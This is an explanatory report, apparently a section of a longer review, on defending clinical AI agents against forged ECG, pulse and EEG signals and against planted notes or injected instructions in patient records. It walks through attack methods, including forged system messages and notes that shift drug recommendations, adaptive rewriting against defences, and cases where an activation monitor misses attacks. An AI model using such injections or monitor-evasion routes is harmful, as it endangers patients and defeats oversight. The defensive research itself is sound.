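The pre-ejection period is the time before blood leaves the heart, and the transit time is how long the wave takes to reach the sensor. According to *Pulse arrival time as a surrogate of blood pressure*, exercise, medication and changes of posture alter the pre-ejection period. It cites an experiment in which 12 healthy volunteers received drugs by infusion, and changes in the pre-ejection period contributed 12 to 35% of the changes in arrival time. At rest the period is steadier. Kortekaas, van Velzen and colleagues (2018) measured it by ultrasound in three groups of 20 volunteers and found that it varied little within each person (*Small intra-individual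 variability of the pre-ejection period*). A check can therefore require closer agreement when the patient is sitting still than when she is climbing stairs.

### From two recordings to a flag

The software begins by putting both recordings on the same clock. It then finds the time *r*ᵢ of each R wave and the time *p*ᵢ at which the corresponding pulse arrives. If *a*ᵢ is the pulse arrival time for beat *i*, then *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, and so

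*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *r*ᵢ) + (*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ).

The interval between two pulses equals the interval between two R waves, plus whatever the delay has changed by from one beat to the next. A constant delay cancels out, and so does a constant error in one of the clocks. A simple mismatch score for a ten-second window is

*D* = |median pulse interval − median ECG interval|.

The software can compute a similar score for the spread of the intervals. The spread would matter if someone used Wang and colleagues' light-based device to fake atrial fibrillation on the wristband. The median intervals might agree, but the pulse would be irregular while the ECG stayed regular.

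Next, the software compares *D* with a threshold for this patient. Setting the threshold by conformal calibration on untampered windows of her signals could limit false alarms to, say, 1%, but that limit would be unreliable if the designers calibrated during a quiet hour in a clinic and she then went for a walk. How many forgeries the check catches depends on what the attacker changes.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the software raises a flag. The agent could then withhold any drug proposal that depends on the rhythm label and ask the nurse for a new recording.

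If an attacker substitutes yesterday's ECG, recorded at the same heart rate, a check that uses only intervals misses the replay because the medians match. A check on the delay *a*ᵢ would detect it, because yesterday's R waves fall at arbitrary moments relative to today's pulses, but this check needs accurate clocks. In *MAD* (2026), a dataset for emotion research, precise synchronisation keeps the peaks of the ECG, the PPG and a sensor of the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat visibly in step. Two consumer devices may not be synchronised that precisely. If their clocks differ by 50 parts per million, they drift apart by 0.18 seconds in an hour, which is comparable to the delay itself. The same clock difference changes an 800-millisecond interval by only 0.04 milliseconds, so it barely affects the interval check.

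Designers can also replace hand-picked features with a prediction. A model predicts one signal from the other, and the software compares the prediction with what the second sensor recorded. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a model that learned to reconstruct PPG from ECG and ECG from PPG, which is the step a predictive check would require. The paper evaluates the model on diagnosing heart disease, not on detecting tampering.

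### An ECG at 150 and a pulse at 75

Suppose an attacker alters a patient's ECG to show 150 evenly spaced beats a minute while her actual pulse is 75. In ten seconds, the ECG contains 25 R waves and the PPG contains 12 or 13 pulses. The median intervals are 400 and 800 milliseconds, so *D* is 400 milliseconds. This is well above a threshold of, say, 50 milliseconds, so the software would detect the mismatch without any information about how the attacker altered the ECG.

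The flag does not identify the forged channel, though. The wristband could be at fault, or both signals could be genuine. In bigeminy, every second heartbeat comes early, before the ventricle has refilled, and may eject too little blood to produce a pulse at the wrist. The ECG then shows exactly twice the pulse rate. *Simultaneous assessment of mechanical and electrical function in Langendorff-perfused ex-vivo mouse hearts* measured the underlying effect in isolated hearts, where the early beats contracted with only half the usual strength. Genuine bigeminy usually has alternating short and long intervals, so 150 evenly spaced beats would still look suspicious. An attacker who knew this could forge alternating intervals instead.

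Atrial fibrillation causes the same difficulty, because some beats come so soon after the previous one that the heart ejects little blood. The home patient's two signals will therefore differ most when her arrhythmia returns, which is when the agent most needs to rely on the ECG.

### A forged heart attack

The ST segment is the stretch of the ECG between the ventricles' electrical spike and the wave that follows it. If it sits too high, the patient may be having a heart attack. If the attacker raises the ST segment by 0.2 millivolts in every beat but leaves the R waves where they are, every interval in the ECG still matches an interval in the pulse, so *D* does not change.

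The pulse contains little information about the ST segment, so a cleverer comparison would not solve the problem. *P2E-VQ* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with similar pulse shapes can have differently shaped ECGs, so software that reconstructs an ECG from a pulse may produce features that the patient's real ECG doesn't have. The paper's method sorts pulse shapes into 4,096 types, looks up ECG fragments that other people produced with the same type of pulse, and averages up to 100 of them. The average is not meant to reproduce the patient's own ECG. It may help to predict disease, but it can't show whether this patient's ST segment is really raised.

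A reconstruction's realistic appearance is not evidence either. In *PPGFlowECG* (2025), five cardiologists tried to tell 50 real ECGs from 50 that a model had generated from PPG, and most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second test, the same cardiologists looked for atrial fibrillation, which shows up in the pulse because it affects the timing of beats. They identified it with 81% accuracy from the PPG alone, 87% when they also had a generated ECG, and 89% when they also had the real one. The two signals share information about rhythm, but not about most of the ECG's shape.

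This can be put more exactly. Let *s*(*e*) be the part of an ECG *e* that affects the pulse, so that

P(pulse | *e*) = P(pulse | *s*(*e*)).

If an attacker replaces *e* with *e*′ and *s*(*e*′) = *s*(*e*), the recorded pulse is as probable given the forged ECG as given the real one. No comparison with the pulse can then tell the two ECGs apart, however good the model, because a cross-modal check can test only what the channels share. In practice, the distinction between shared and unshared information is less clear, since a real heart attack can raise the ST segment and also weaken the pulse. But many real heart attacks leave the pulse looking normal, so a normal pulse would not prove that a raised ST segment is false.

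Jia and Liao's slow waves, which mostly imitated heart attacks, were probably too small and gradual to move the R waves. If so, the wristband offers almost no protection against them.

### When genuine signals disagree

Ordinary measurement problems, not attacks, will cause most disagreements between signals. *Erratic Pulse Oximetry Pulse Rate With Preserved Oxygen Saturation*, a 2026 case report about a patient with white nail polish, says that movement, poor circulation, ambient light or something that blocks the light can make a light sensor's pulse rate differ from the heart rate. The patient's oxygen reading remained normal while her pulse rate was erratic, so one believable reading from a sensor doesn't mean its other readings are correct. *Position: Beyond Prediction*, a paper on language-model agents that interpret waveforms, says that movement can make a PPG look like an irregular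 rhythm, and that slow drift in an ECG's baseline can distort the ST segment. On the patch, a loose electrode can hide R waves, and software that mistakes another wave for an R wave can double the heart rate.

Occasional early beats matter less. *Assessment of pulse rate variability by the method of pulse frequency demodulation* compared overnight pulse and ECG recordings from 30 people, three of whom had fairly frequent early beats from the ventricles. These beats did not substantially affect the agreement between the two signals in five-minute segments where they made up less than about 10% of beats. Above 10%, the pulse showed more rapid variation than the ECG. The analysis excluded any pulse interval that differed from the local average by 12% or more. A forgery check can't discard intervals so freely, because the unusual intervals may be forged.

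Designers can reduce false flags by testing signal quality first and returning "cannot compare" when the wristband's motion sensor detects vigorous movement or an electrode has lost contact. However, an attacker could exploit this by degrading a signal, which is easier than forging it convincingly. The agent should therefore treat "cannot compare" as missing evidence, not as agreement.

### From false alarms to forgeries

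Engineers first compared heart signals to catch errors, and later to catch attackers. Zong's *Reduction of False Critical ECG Alarms using Waveform Features* describes a 2015 competition entry that used pulses in arterial pressure or PPG, beat by beat, to reject false alarms for five dangerous heart rhythms. If the ECG monitor indicates that the heart has stopped but pulses keep arriving, the alarm is probably false. A security check should instead respond to this conflict by calling a person to the bedside, because someone who forged a steady pulse could use such a filter to silence the alarm in a real emergency.

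In *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018) applied the comparison to deliberate tampering, using arterial pressure as a trusted reference for the ECG. Their software scales both signals from 0 to 1 and plots three seconds of one against the other, which produces a looping curve. It then lays a 50-by-50 grid over the curve and marks each cell the curve passes through, turning the relationship between the signals into a small black-and-white image.

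For each patient, the software builds one set of images from ten minutes of the patient's own blood pressure and ECG, and another from the same blood pressure combined with other people's ECGs. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, finds the ten patterns that best summarise each set. The software then rebuilds every new image from each set of patterns, and raises an alert if the patterns from the mismatched set reproduce the image more accurately. It learns the relationship between the two signals from data and does not need to locate individual heartbeats.

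Cai and Venkatasubramanian tested it on 33 people, 21 of them with arrhythmias, using 25 minutes of new data from each.

| ECG presented to the detector | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The patient's own, unaltered | 3.78% |
| From another person in the group | 99.53% |
| From a person outside the group | 98.86% |
| Synthetic, with the patient's own heart rate and wave shapes | 98.23% |
| Synthetic, with an altered heart rate | 98.69% |

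With the roles reversed, the detector used the ECG to check the pressure signal. It caught 99.29% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 6.04% of genuine windows. Even a false-alarm rate of 3.78% would mean about 1,090 false alerts a day for someone monitored around the clock.

These high detection rates cover only one kind of forgery. Every test replaced a stretch of ECG with one recorded or generated separately, whose beats did not line up with the patient's blood pressure. Even the synthetic ECG that imitated her wave shapes had R waves at the wrong times. A detector could score well by noticing the misalignment alone. None of the tests altered the ST segment while leaving the beats in place, so the results do not contradict the argument above. Scaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 also removes the evidence of any forgery that only makes the whole ECG taller or shorter.

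The method assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the reference signal, which Cai and Venkatasubramanian call a strong assumption. To meet it, they suggest measuring blood pressure in the watch that runs the detector. They expect each detector to need retraining as the patient's health changes. The ten-minute training takes place in a secure location, since an attacker who was present could train the detector to accept a forgery as normal.

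### Attacks that keep the beats in place

An adversarial perturbation is harder to catch than a substituted ECG because it leaves most of the original recording intact. *Beyond Input Stability*, a 2026 preprint on wearable heart monitors, tested such attacks on 87,906 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard public collection. Its classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Without an attack, the classifier's arrhythmia recall, the share of abnormal beats it found, was 96.2%.

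A direct attack, which moved the input values one step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, reduced recall to 50.9%. An attack computed on a substitute model and transferred to the random forest reduced it to 45.3%, so keeping the classifier secret did not protect it. The transferred attack may have reduced recall more because decision trees change their output in jumps, which leaves no smooth gradient for a direct attack to follow.

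The preprint then reports an attempt to detect attacks that smooth the signal's amplitude by checking whether the ECG alone looked physiologically normal. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the checks scored between 0.274 and 0.553. The preprint describes this range as near chance, but 0.274 is well below chance, meaning the attacked recordings usually looked more normal than clean ones on that check. Reversing the check would give an AUC of 0.726, but designers would know to reverse it only if they had already seen the attack.

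*Beyond Input Stability* concludes that a robust defence has to compare several signals, but presents this as an open research problem. The idea could not have been tested on the MIT-BIH recordings because, as Cai and Venkatasubramanian note, the database contains only ECGs. The negative result is a good reason to try a second signal, but it is not evidence that one would work.

Whether a cross-modal check would work depends on what the software compares. If the attack leaves every R wave in place, the ECG and the pulse still agree beat for beat, and a check on the raw signals won't detect it. But the classifier's label may conflict with the pulse. When Han and colleagues altered recordings of atrial fibrillation so that the network called them "normal", their changes were too subtle to have rearranged the beats. A wristband on the same patient would have shown an irregular pulse, contradicting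 the label. An early beat that the classifier calls normal may also produce a weak or missing pulse. The agent's designers should therefore compare the wristband's signal with both the ECG patch's waveform and the label the classifier gives it.

Checks on a single signal may do better against cruder tampering. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) uses recordings from 54 people doing seven activities to look for relationships between ECG features that are unique to each person and persist across activities. Such a model could detect that an ECG belongs to someone else, but it might miss a small perturbation of the patient's own ECG, which leaves most of her personal features intact.

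### Detectors that watch many channels

Newer systems learn the relationships among six or more channels at once. Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026), in *DSTAN-Med*, train a model with two parallel attention mechanisms, one relating the channels to each other and the other relating moments in time. They tested it on vital signs and continuous waveforms from intensive care, and on wearable-sensor data from 15 healthy people. None of these datasets contains a real attack, so they simulated four kinds: a sudden spike, a frozen value, a slow drift and a constant offset. The simulated attacker has network access but no knowledge of the detector, keeps each value within a plausible range and alters one channel at a time.

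| Dataset | Attacks detected | Gain over the best earlier method, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, vital signs | 73.3% | 7.7 |
| Intensive care, waveforms | 72.5% | 8.3 |
| Wearable sensors | 68.2% | 7.4 |

These figures are for the smallest simulated attacks, such as an offset of half to one standard deviation. Between a quarter and a third of them went undetected. In a separate test with mixed attacks, the full network detected 88.6%. It detected 76.7% when it could relate only the channels to each other, and 79.4% when it could relate only moments in time. Much of its success therefore comes from detecting odd changes in a signal, which does not require a second channel.

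Hasan and colleagues report precision instead of a false-alarm rate. On the vital signs, 87.6% of alarms were correct, but attacks were common in the test. Each time step had a 5% chance of starting one, so more than half of the 15-step windows would have contained an attack. If the precision figure refers to windows, at least 12% of clean windows must have triggered an alarm. In a hospital where attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false.

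To reduce false alarms, the system adds a plausibility filter, which cancels an alarm if every reading is within its normal limits and has not changed too fast. Heart rate must stay between 20 and 300 beats a minute and change by no more than 5 per step. At 25 steps a second, an attacker could raise the reported rate from 75 to 150 in 0.6 seconds without breaking either limit. If the other channels were also within their limits, the filter would cancel the alarm, even if one of them showed a pulse of 75.

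Hasan and colleagues reply that an attacker without live knowledge of the patient could not deceive clinicians while staying within all the limits. But they allow their attacker to intercept data in transit, and such an attacker could read the patient's current values before changing them. In their tests, the system detected 88.6% of attacks with the filter and 88.4% without it. A filter that only cancels alarms can't increase the number of attacks detected, so the small gain presumably reflects differences between training runs. They did not test attackers who design their changes around the filter.

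Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, build a model of a single patient. The model covers eight channels, including the ECG's heart rate and the light sensor's pulse rate, and connects any two whose readings are correlated. A graph network combines information from connected channels, and a recurrent network uses the last ten time steps to predict the next reading. A second network then detects attacks from the pattern of prediction errors over time.

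The data came from a single person, with 40 simulated attacks of five kinds. Alkhammash and colleagues trained the detector on 25 of the attacks and tested it on the other 15. It caught 97.3% of attacked windows and wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean ones. A plain threshold on the prediction errors caught 98.1%, but it also flagged 99.5% of the clean windows. Telling attacked windows from clean ones therefore required looking at the pattern of errors, at least with the threshold they chose.

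In one of the five attacks, which closely resembles the example of 150 and 75, the pulse rate slowly drifts upward while the ECG's heart rate stays the same. The detector caught 96% of the windows containing this drift. Those windows come from only three attacks of this kind, however, and the detector had trained on five others. The test also counted deviations of less than half a standard deviation as normal, so it did not penalise the detector for missing very small changes.

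A more serious uncertainty is what the predictive model reads during an attack. In one place the paper describes giving the model only clean historical data, but in another it describes basing each prediction on the latest received measurement, which the attacker may have altered. The model predicts only 7.4% more accurately than assuming that the next reading will equal the last, yet using its errors in place of the raw readings raised the share of attacked windows detected from 46.4% to 97.3%. If the model had access to the unaltered readings, that would explain the improvement, but a hospital would not have those readings during an attack.

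## How can text be checked against the patient's signals and findings?

A second sensor can contradict the ECG only about things that both measure, and checks on text have a similar limit. Suppose the home patient now takes a blood thinner, and a letter from an outside clinic enters her record. According to the letter, her heart rhythm has been regular for the past week, she has no history of bleeding, and she no longer needs the drug. If the letter is false and the agent relies on it, she could lose her protection against a stroke.

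To check the letter, software extracts measurements from the signals and splits the text into separate claims. It then compares each claim with the relevant measurements and acts on the result.

| Claim in the letter | What the software compares it with | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular rhythm for the past week | Heartbeat intervals from the patch for that week | Contradicted | Remove the claim and alert the nurse |
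| No history of bleeding | Nothing that her sensors measure | Untestable | Keep the claim, marked as unconfirmed |
| Blood thinner no longer needed | Her age, diagnosis and other findings | Unsupported | Remove the claim and decide again |

### Turning a signal into facts

*Position: Beyond Prediction* proposes that another person should be able to recompute every statement about a waveform. Each measured fact therefore needs a signal quality rating, an exact time and lead, and a measurement with units. One such fact might be that the patient's patch recorded 920 heartbeats with good signal quality from 14:00 to 14:10, at intervals between 430 and 1,150 milliseconds.

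Language models are unreliable at producing such numbers directly, so this design computes them with ordinary code. A log called the verification ledger records the tool, its settings and version, and the stretch of signal it used. A "critic" component checks for contradictions, such as a conclusion that the rhythm is irregular when the intervals are constant, and can trigger a new measurement. If the evidence is still poor, the system declines to answer or refers the case to a person.

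The paper is a proposal and reports no test of such a system. Rerunning a calculation proves only that the number follows from the recording, so a forged recording will produce the same false number every time.

### Comparing claims with facts

Often there is nothing to compare a claim with. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) had a language model write reports on the ECGs of 1,083 patients, using diagnostic criteria retrieved from a library of 47. One criterion is that the ventricles' electrical spike lasts at least 120 milliseconds. Fixed rules then compared the criteria in each report with measurements from the patient's ECG.

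In 46.8% of the reports, at least one criterion failed the check. The measurements contradicted only eight of the 647 criteria that the rules withdrew. The other 639 had no numerical test. The library's untestable criteria include blood potassium and heart wall thickness, which the ECG measurements do not contain. The review component of *ATRIA* (2026), another ECG reporting system, similarly flagged advice about troponin blood tests because the analysis behind the report contained no troponin data.

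Diagnoses that the experts had not made were as common after the check as before, because the rules withdrew only the stated criterion and left the diagnosis in place. An agent therefore has to decide again after removing a claim, or the claim may still determine the outcome. A diagnosis could also be wrong when its criterion passed the check. Of 204 criteria that passed and corresponded to a code in the cardiologists' reports, the cardiologists had recorded the matching finding for only 27.5%.

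In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to check the numbers, trends, risk scores and citations in diabetes risk reports against the underlying data. In one test, they altered a report to say that a patient's fasting blood sugar was rising when the record showed it was stable. The software showed the discrepancy to the physician without editing the report. The rules caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms in 12 correct cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 78%.

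Shueh and colleagues also had a language model check whether guideline passages supported the report's recommendations. The model missed four of 20 unsupported recommendations. For three of those four, it returned "uncertain", which the software counted as a pass. The software should have counted "uncertain" as missing evidence, as with "cannot compare" in the signal checks.

The text and the signal must also describe the same time. *SHIFT-M3* (Khan and Siddique, 2026) trained a small model to catch records that mix up two patients. The model compares a written interpretation of an ECG with the clinical report filed alongside it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of correct pairs, it caught 97.6% of the cases where the report belonged to someone else, but it also flagged 87.0% of pairs from the same patient on different visits. The home patient's arrhythmia comes and goes, so a letter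 about a regular rhythm in March and a recording of an irregular one in April could both be accurate. If a claim has no date, the software should treat it as untestable.

In this study, GPT-4o wrote the ECG interpretations from both the measurements and the clinical report, so the interpretation and the report were likely to agree. This weakness would matter more against an attacker. If the patient's agent described her signals the same way, it could copy a false sentence from the letter into the ECG description, and the comparison would then appear to confirm it.

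### Why the check has to run separately

A single model asked whether the letter and the signals agree may miss a conflict, because models that read both tend to follow the text. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested a small medical model on 100 photographs of the retina that showed either bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. With an outline drawn around the lesion, the model named the right condition 75% of the time. When they added a sentence suggesting the wrong one, accuracy fell to 46%. Asking the model to describe the lesions step by step first lowered accuracy further, to 36%. These results come from a single model with one billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

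*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine, with a language model that combined text, sound and video. The model was right in 90 to 98% of cases when the sources agreed, but in only 17 to 59% when they conflicted. Comparing separate predictions from each source revealed conflicts much better. On one dataset, the predictions from video alone and from text alone disagreed in 73% of the conflicting cases and 27% of the others.

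The check does not necessarily need a different model, though. *The Model Knows Better* found that models often changed their answer because of a planted note. When asked separately whether the patient's findings supported the note, the same models rejected it in 84 to 89% of these cases. It matters that the model judges the note without having to answer the clinical question at the same time.

### AegisAgent: motion sensors and text

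*AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that compares text with a body signal to protect language models that interpret motion sensor readings. These models recognise activities such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. They do not diagnose disease, but mistaking a fall for normal walking could still be dangerous. Software summarises the sensor readings in words or numbers, for instance as a step frequency, and puts the summary into the model's prompt. An attacker can change the readings, the summary or the rest of the prompt.

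AegisAgent's first check sanitises the input by reducing the influence of outlying sensor values and removing or giving less weight to words on lists of suspicious terms. A semantic check then compares movement features with the context, such as the user's location, and reports a conflict if a mismatch score exceeds 0.35.

The timing check uses dynamic time warping, the same flexible matching that Liu and colleagues applied to time series, to measure the distance *d* between the cleaned motion signal and a second signal drawn from the context. For a window of *T* readings,

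score = 1/(1 + *d*/*T*),

and a score below 0.6 counts as a conflict. With 100 readings and a distance of 50, the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67, which passes. With a distance of 100, the score is 0.5, which fails. The cutoff corresponds to an average mismatch of two-thirds of a unit per reading, so it makes sense only if both signals are on a suitable scale. Warping also tolerates short delays, so this score would be a poor way to detect an ECG that is slightly out of step with the pulse.

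When a check fails, a planning component chooses repairs. A language model can then follow several lines of reasoning about the cleaned prompt, any of which can force a new attempt.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested AegisAgent with 15 attacks on five systems, using three public datasets. It detected about 85% of the attacks on average. Attack success, the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong, fell from an average of 61% to 32%. The undefended rates are identical for all five systems, which suggests that the team did not measure them separately.

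Removing the semantic and timing checks reduced detection to between 46 and 49%, so comparing the signal with the text clearly helped. Removing the final reasoning step reduced it to 7 or 8%, so the defence depends heavily on a language model that still reads any planted text the cleaning missed.

The attackers in these tests could know everything about the activity-recognition models, but none of them adapted an attack to AegisAgent. The paper also does not report a separate false-alarm rate for unaltered inputs. A hospital could not tell from these results how often a similar check would interrupt care, or how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

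### Testing judgments against findings

*The Model Knows Better* applies the comparison to clinical text. Its defence separates a patient's findings (symptoms, examination results and test results) from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. A judgment may influence the decision only if the findings and general medical knowledge support it.

In the paper's main example, a newborn has been exposed to HIV, and the mother's viral load is detectable. A system of cooperating models correctly recommends preventive treatment with zidovudine. An attacker then adds a note that cites an expert consensus in favour of reassurance and follow-up, and the system changes its recommendation. The defence starts at this point, after the initial decision:

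1. A small model, the labeler, reads the record one sentence at a time and marks each sentence as a finding or a judgment.
2. A larger model, the screener, looks for judgments that support the decision or rule out an alternative. If it finds none, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the checker tests every judgment against the findings, without seeing the system's decision.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

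Here the checker keeps a true statement that the newborn is at high risk and rejects the planted note, and the system returns to zidovudine. Because the labeler reads one sentence at a time, a planted sentence cannot change how it marks the others.

The researchers tested the defence on 591 exam questions from the public MedQA collection, with eight kinds of planted text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong one the attacker had chosen. MDAgents and MedAgents are systems of cooperating models. PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text, was the strongest existing defence they tested.

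| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Findings check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. PromptArmor stopped nearly all the planted commands but missed many notes that read like ordinary clinical opinion. Cooperation between models did not reliably protect them because every model read the same planted text. In MDAgents with Llama, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds of records with an attack.

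The defence was less effective on retrieved documents. In the MPIB benchmark, one of the documents contains an unsafe recommendation and the system answers in free text. With the defence, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. This benchmark is closer to the home patient's situation when her agent retrieves a doctored guideline.

#### Attackers who adapt

The researchers also wrote three attacks on the defence itself, one for each of its models. One presented a recommendation as a finding, another argued against the alternatives without naming the attacker's choice, and the last described its recommendation as already verified. In 100 cases, these attacks succeeded 19 to 52% of the time without the defence and 3 to 14% with it.

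An attacker who could revise the text did much better. A language model rewrote the planted passage up to five times, each time after seeing the system's answer. It succeeded in 54 to 84% of cases without the defence and 27 to 35% with it. This attacker did not know about the defence, and the attacks designed around the defence did not learn from the system's answers. An attacker who knew about the defence and also learned from the answers would probably succeed more often. They would need to see the agent's answers, which may be easy for a patient or relative but harder for an outside clinic.

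#### What each step contributes, and what it costs in true information

In a smaller test with two of the attacks, the researchers removed one step at a time. Without the labeler, attack success on MDAgents rose from 10% to 26%, because the planted text could serve as evidence for itself. Without the screener, protection was no better, but the system had to answer again far more often. Without the checker, the software deleted every judgment in a suspicious record, which reduced attack success to 5% but lost more true information.

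Even the full defence loses some of the accuracy gained from true notes. MDAgents with Qwen answered 89% of the MedQA questions correctly from the original records. Adding a true note that pointed to the right answer raised accuracy to 98%, but only to 93% when the defence was used. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy was 37% without the note, 83% with it, and 52% with both the note and the defence.

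These losses occur because the checker can confirm only information the model already has. Of the removed true notes that led to a wrong answer, 92% concerned questions that the system also got wrong without the note. The defence may therefore discard a specialist's advice in the unusual cases where the agent needs it most. Showing the nurse a rejected judgment would be safer than deleting it silently, at least when it comes from a known clinician. *The Model Knows Better* suggests giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which could also reduce these losses.

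Separating the findings first is still better than asking a model to clean the whole record at once. In a test on 50 of the hardest cases, the checker's model read everything together and listed the sentences it found unsupported. Its list included parts of the case description and the true notes, and accuracy with a true note fell to 34%.

### Reading the model's internal state

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, use a different method to keep the check away from suspect text. Their judge is a language model that reads a plain-language description of what happens inside the clinical model while it writes its answer. The judge is never given the patient's letter or image.

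The clinical model, Gemma 3, answers as usual. Software then extracts its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes for each word or part of a word in the answer. A second network, the verbaliser, turns these numbers into short descriptions. Its developers trained it together with another network that had to rebuild the numbers from the descriptions alone, which rewarded descriptions that preserved information. The judge reads all the descriptions and decides whether a planted instruction has influenced the model.

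Hauke and colleagues used 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images. The planted text told the model either to leave out diagnoses and write a reassuring summary, or to favour two drugs without disclosing it. It was written as a style guide or as a forged system message, which imitates the markers that separate the operator's instructions from other text. For comparison, the same judge also read the model's answers.

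| Attack through a letter | Flagged from the internal state | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses left out, style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Diagnoses left out, forged system message | 90% | 2% |
| Drugs favoured, style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Drugs favoured, forged system message | 14% | 0% |

For images, the judge flagged 79 to 95% of attacks when it used the internal state and 21 to 53% when it used the answer. It wrongly flagged at most two of the 50 unaltered letters and one of the 19 unaltered images. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. A doctor who saw only such a summary of the home patient's record would probably not notice the manipulation.

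The monitor did worst against the most successful attack. When a letter contained the forged system message, the model recommended nifedipine, one of the two drugs, in all 50 cases, and the judge caught only seven. On Llama 3.3, the monitor again caught nearly all the omissions, but it flagged the nifedipine attack in 12% of cases, no more often than it flagged unaltered letters.

The judge's instructions described the general types of attack in the test, so these rates may not hold for unfamiliar types. Hauke and colleagues did not try attacks built to evade the monitor. An attacker can also still influence the judge indirectly, because the planted text shapes the activations that the verbaliser describes. A hospital would also need access to the model's activations, which it may not have if it uses a commercial model over the internet.

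### When the findings are false

The defence in *The Model Knows Better* compares text only with other text. It treats the findings in the record as true, and its threat model excludes forged ones. If the outside clinic's letter falsely stated that a monitor had recorded a regular rhythm all week, the labeler would mark this as a finding and the checker would use it as evidence. The internal-state monitor might not help either, because Hauke and colleagues tested it on planted instructions, and a model reasoning normally from a false test result is not following an instruction.

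Where a sensor measures something directly, the agent's software could give the checker that independent measurement instead of the written claim. The checker would then compare the clinic's advice with the irregular heartbeats recorded by the patch, regardless of how the rhythm was described in the letter. Laboratory values could come straight from the laboratory's system, with a record of their provenance. No sensor can confirm the patient's history of bleeding, so that claim would still need to be checked against a trusted source or with the patient.

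No published test appears to combine these parts in a clinical agent. AegisAgent compares text with a body signal but does not diagnose. *The Model Knows Better* evaluates diagnoses and treatments without using body signals. A combined check would protect the patient only against an attacker who can change the letter but not the patch's recording.

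## What if the attacker can influence both channels?

An attacker who can change both the letter and the patch's recording can write that the patient's rhythm has been regular and supply a matching ECG. The comparison would find no conflict, and the agent would treat one forgery as confirmation of the other.

Agreement between two channels is evidence that both are genuine only if tampering would usually have made them disagree. Suppose genuine pairs of recordings agree 95% of the time, and an attacker who can alter one recording makes the pair agree 2% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the pair is genuine by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. If the attacker can alter both recordings and make them agree 95% of the time, the factor is 1 and agreement provides no evidence that the pair is genuine. How the two channels reach the agent therefore matters, because it affects whether an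 attacker can alter both.

| Arrangement | Example in the patient's home | What an attacker needs to falsify both |
|---|---|---|
| Two models read one signal | Two rhythm classifiers read the patch's ECG | One change to that ECG |
| Two sensors share a device or network | The patch and the wristband report through her phone | Control of the phone |
| Two signals arrive by separate routes | The patch reports through her phone, and a visiting nurse records an ECG on other equipment | Two coordinated attacks |

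### An agent that takes commands from the brain

The most detailed test of this problem is Tai's study of agents that act on brain signals. It used 5,400 EEG recordings from 60 people who had moved, or imagined moving, their left or right fist. A decoder classified each recording as "left" or "right", and the agent chose the matching cursor command, a harmless stand-in for a real tool. Tai trained two decoders ten times with different random seeds and attacked 80 recordings each time. On unaltered recordings, the decoders were right 78% and 79% of the time and disagreed 17% of the time.

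One attack changes only the agent's context. The attacker inserts a request for the opposite command through an untrusted source, such as a web page, and leaves the EEG unchanged. No monitor that checks only the EEG can detect this, because it receives the same recordings with and without the attack and so raises flags at the same rate. For the same reason, a filter on the home patient's ECG can't detect a planted message.

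Another attack alters the EEG before it reaches the decoders. Both decoders receive the same numbers, so a single perturbation can push both towards the wrong command. Suppose the first decoder scores "left" above "right" by a margin of 2 and the second by a margin of 3. If some direction of change reduces those margins by 50 and 40 per unit, a step of 0.08 reduces them by 4 and 3.2, and both decoders switch to "right". This calculation ignores the decoders' curvature, which Tai's condition takes into account. The attacker searches for such a direction by minimising the two decoders' combined error on the wrong command. In the main test, no reading moved by more than about 8% of the signal's standard deviation.

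### The chance that both decoders fail

Let *A* be the event that the first decoder returns the attacker's command, and *B* the event that the second one does. If the agent acts only when they agree, then

P(unauthorised action) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(agent acts | *A* and *B*).

The last factor depends on the agent's policy. It is 1 if the agent acts whenever the decoders agree, and lower if a person must approve the action.

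The middle factor is easy to get wrong. Suppose each decoder fails in 50 of 100 attacks. If both fail in the same 50, the joint failure rate is 50%. If the second decoder fails only in the 50 attacks that the first one withstands, the joint rate is 0%. The familiar answer of 25% is correct only if the failures are independent, so that the second decoder fails in exactly half of the attacks that fool the first. In general, with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

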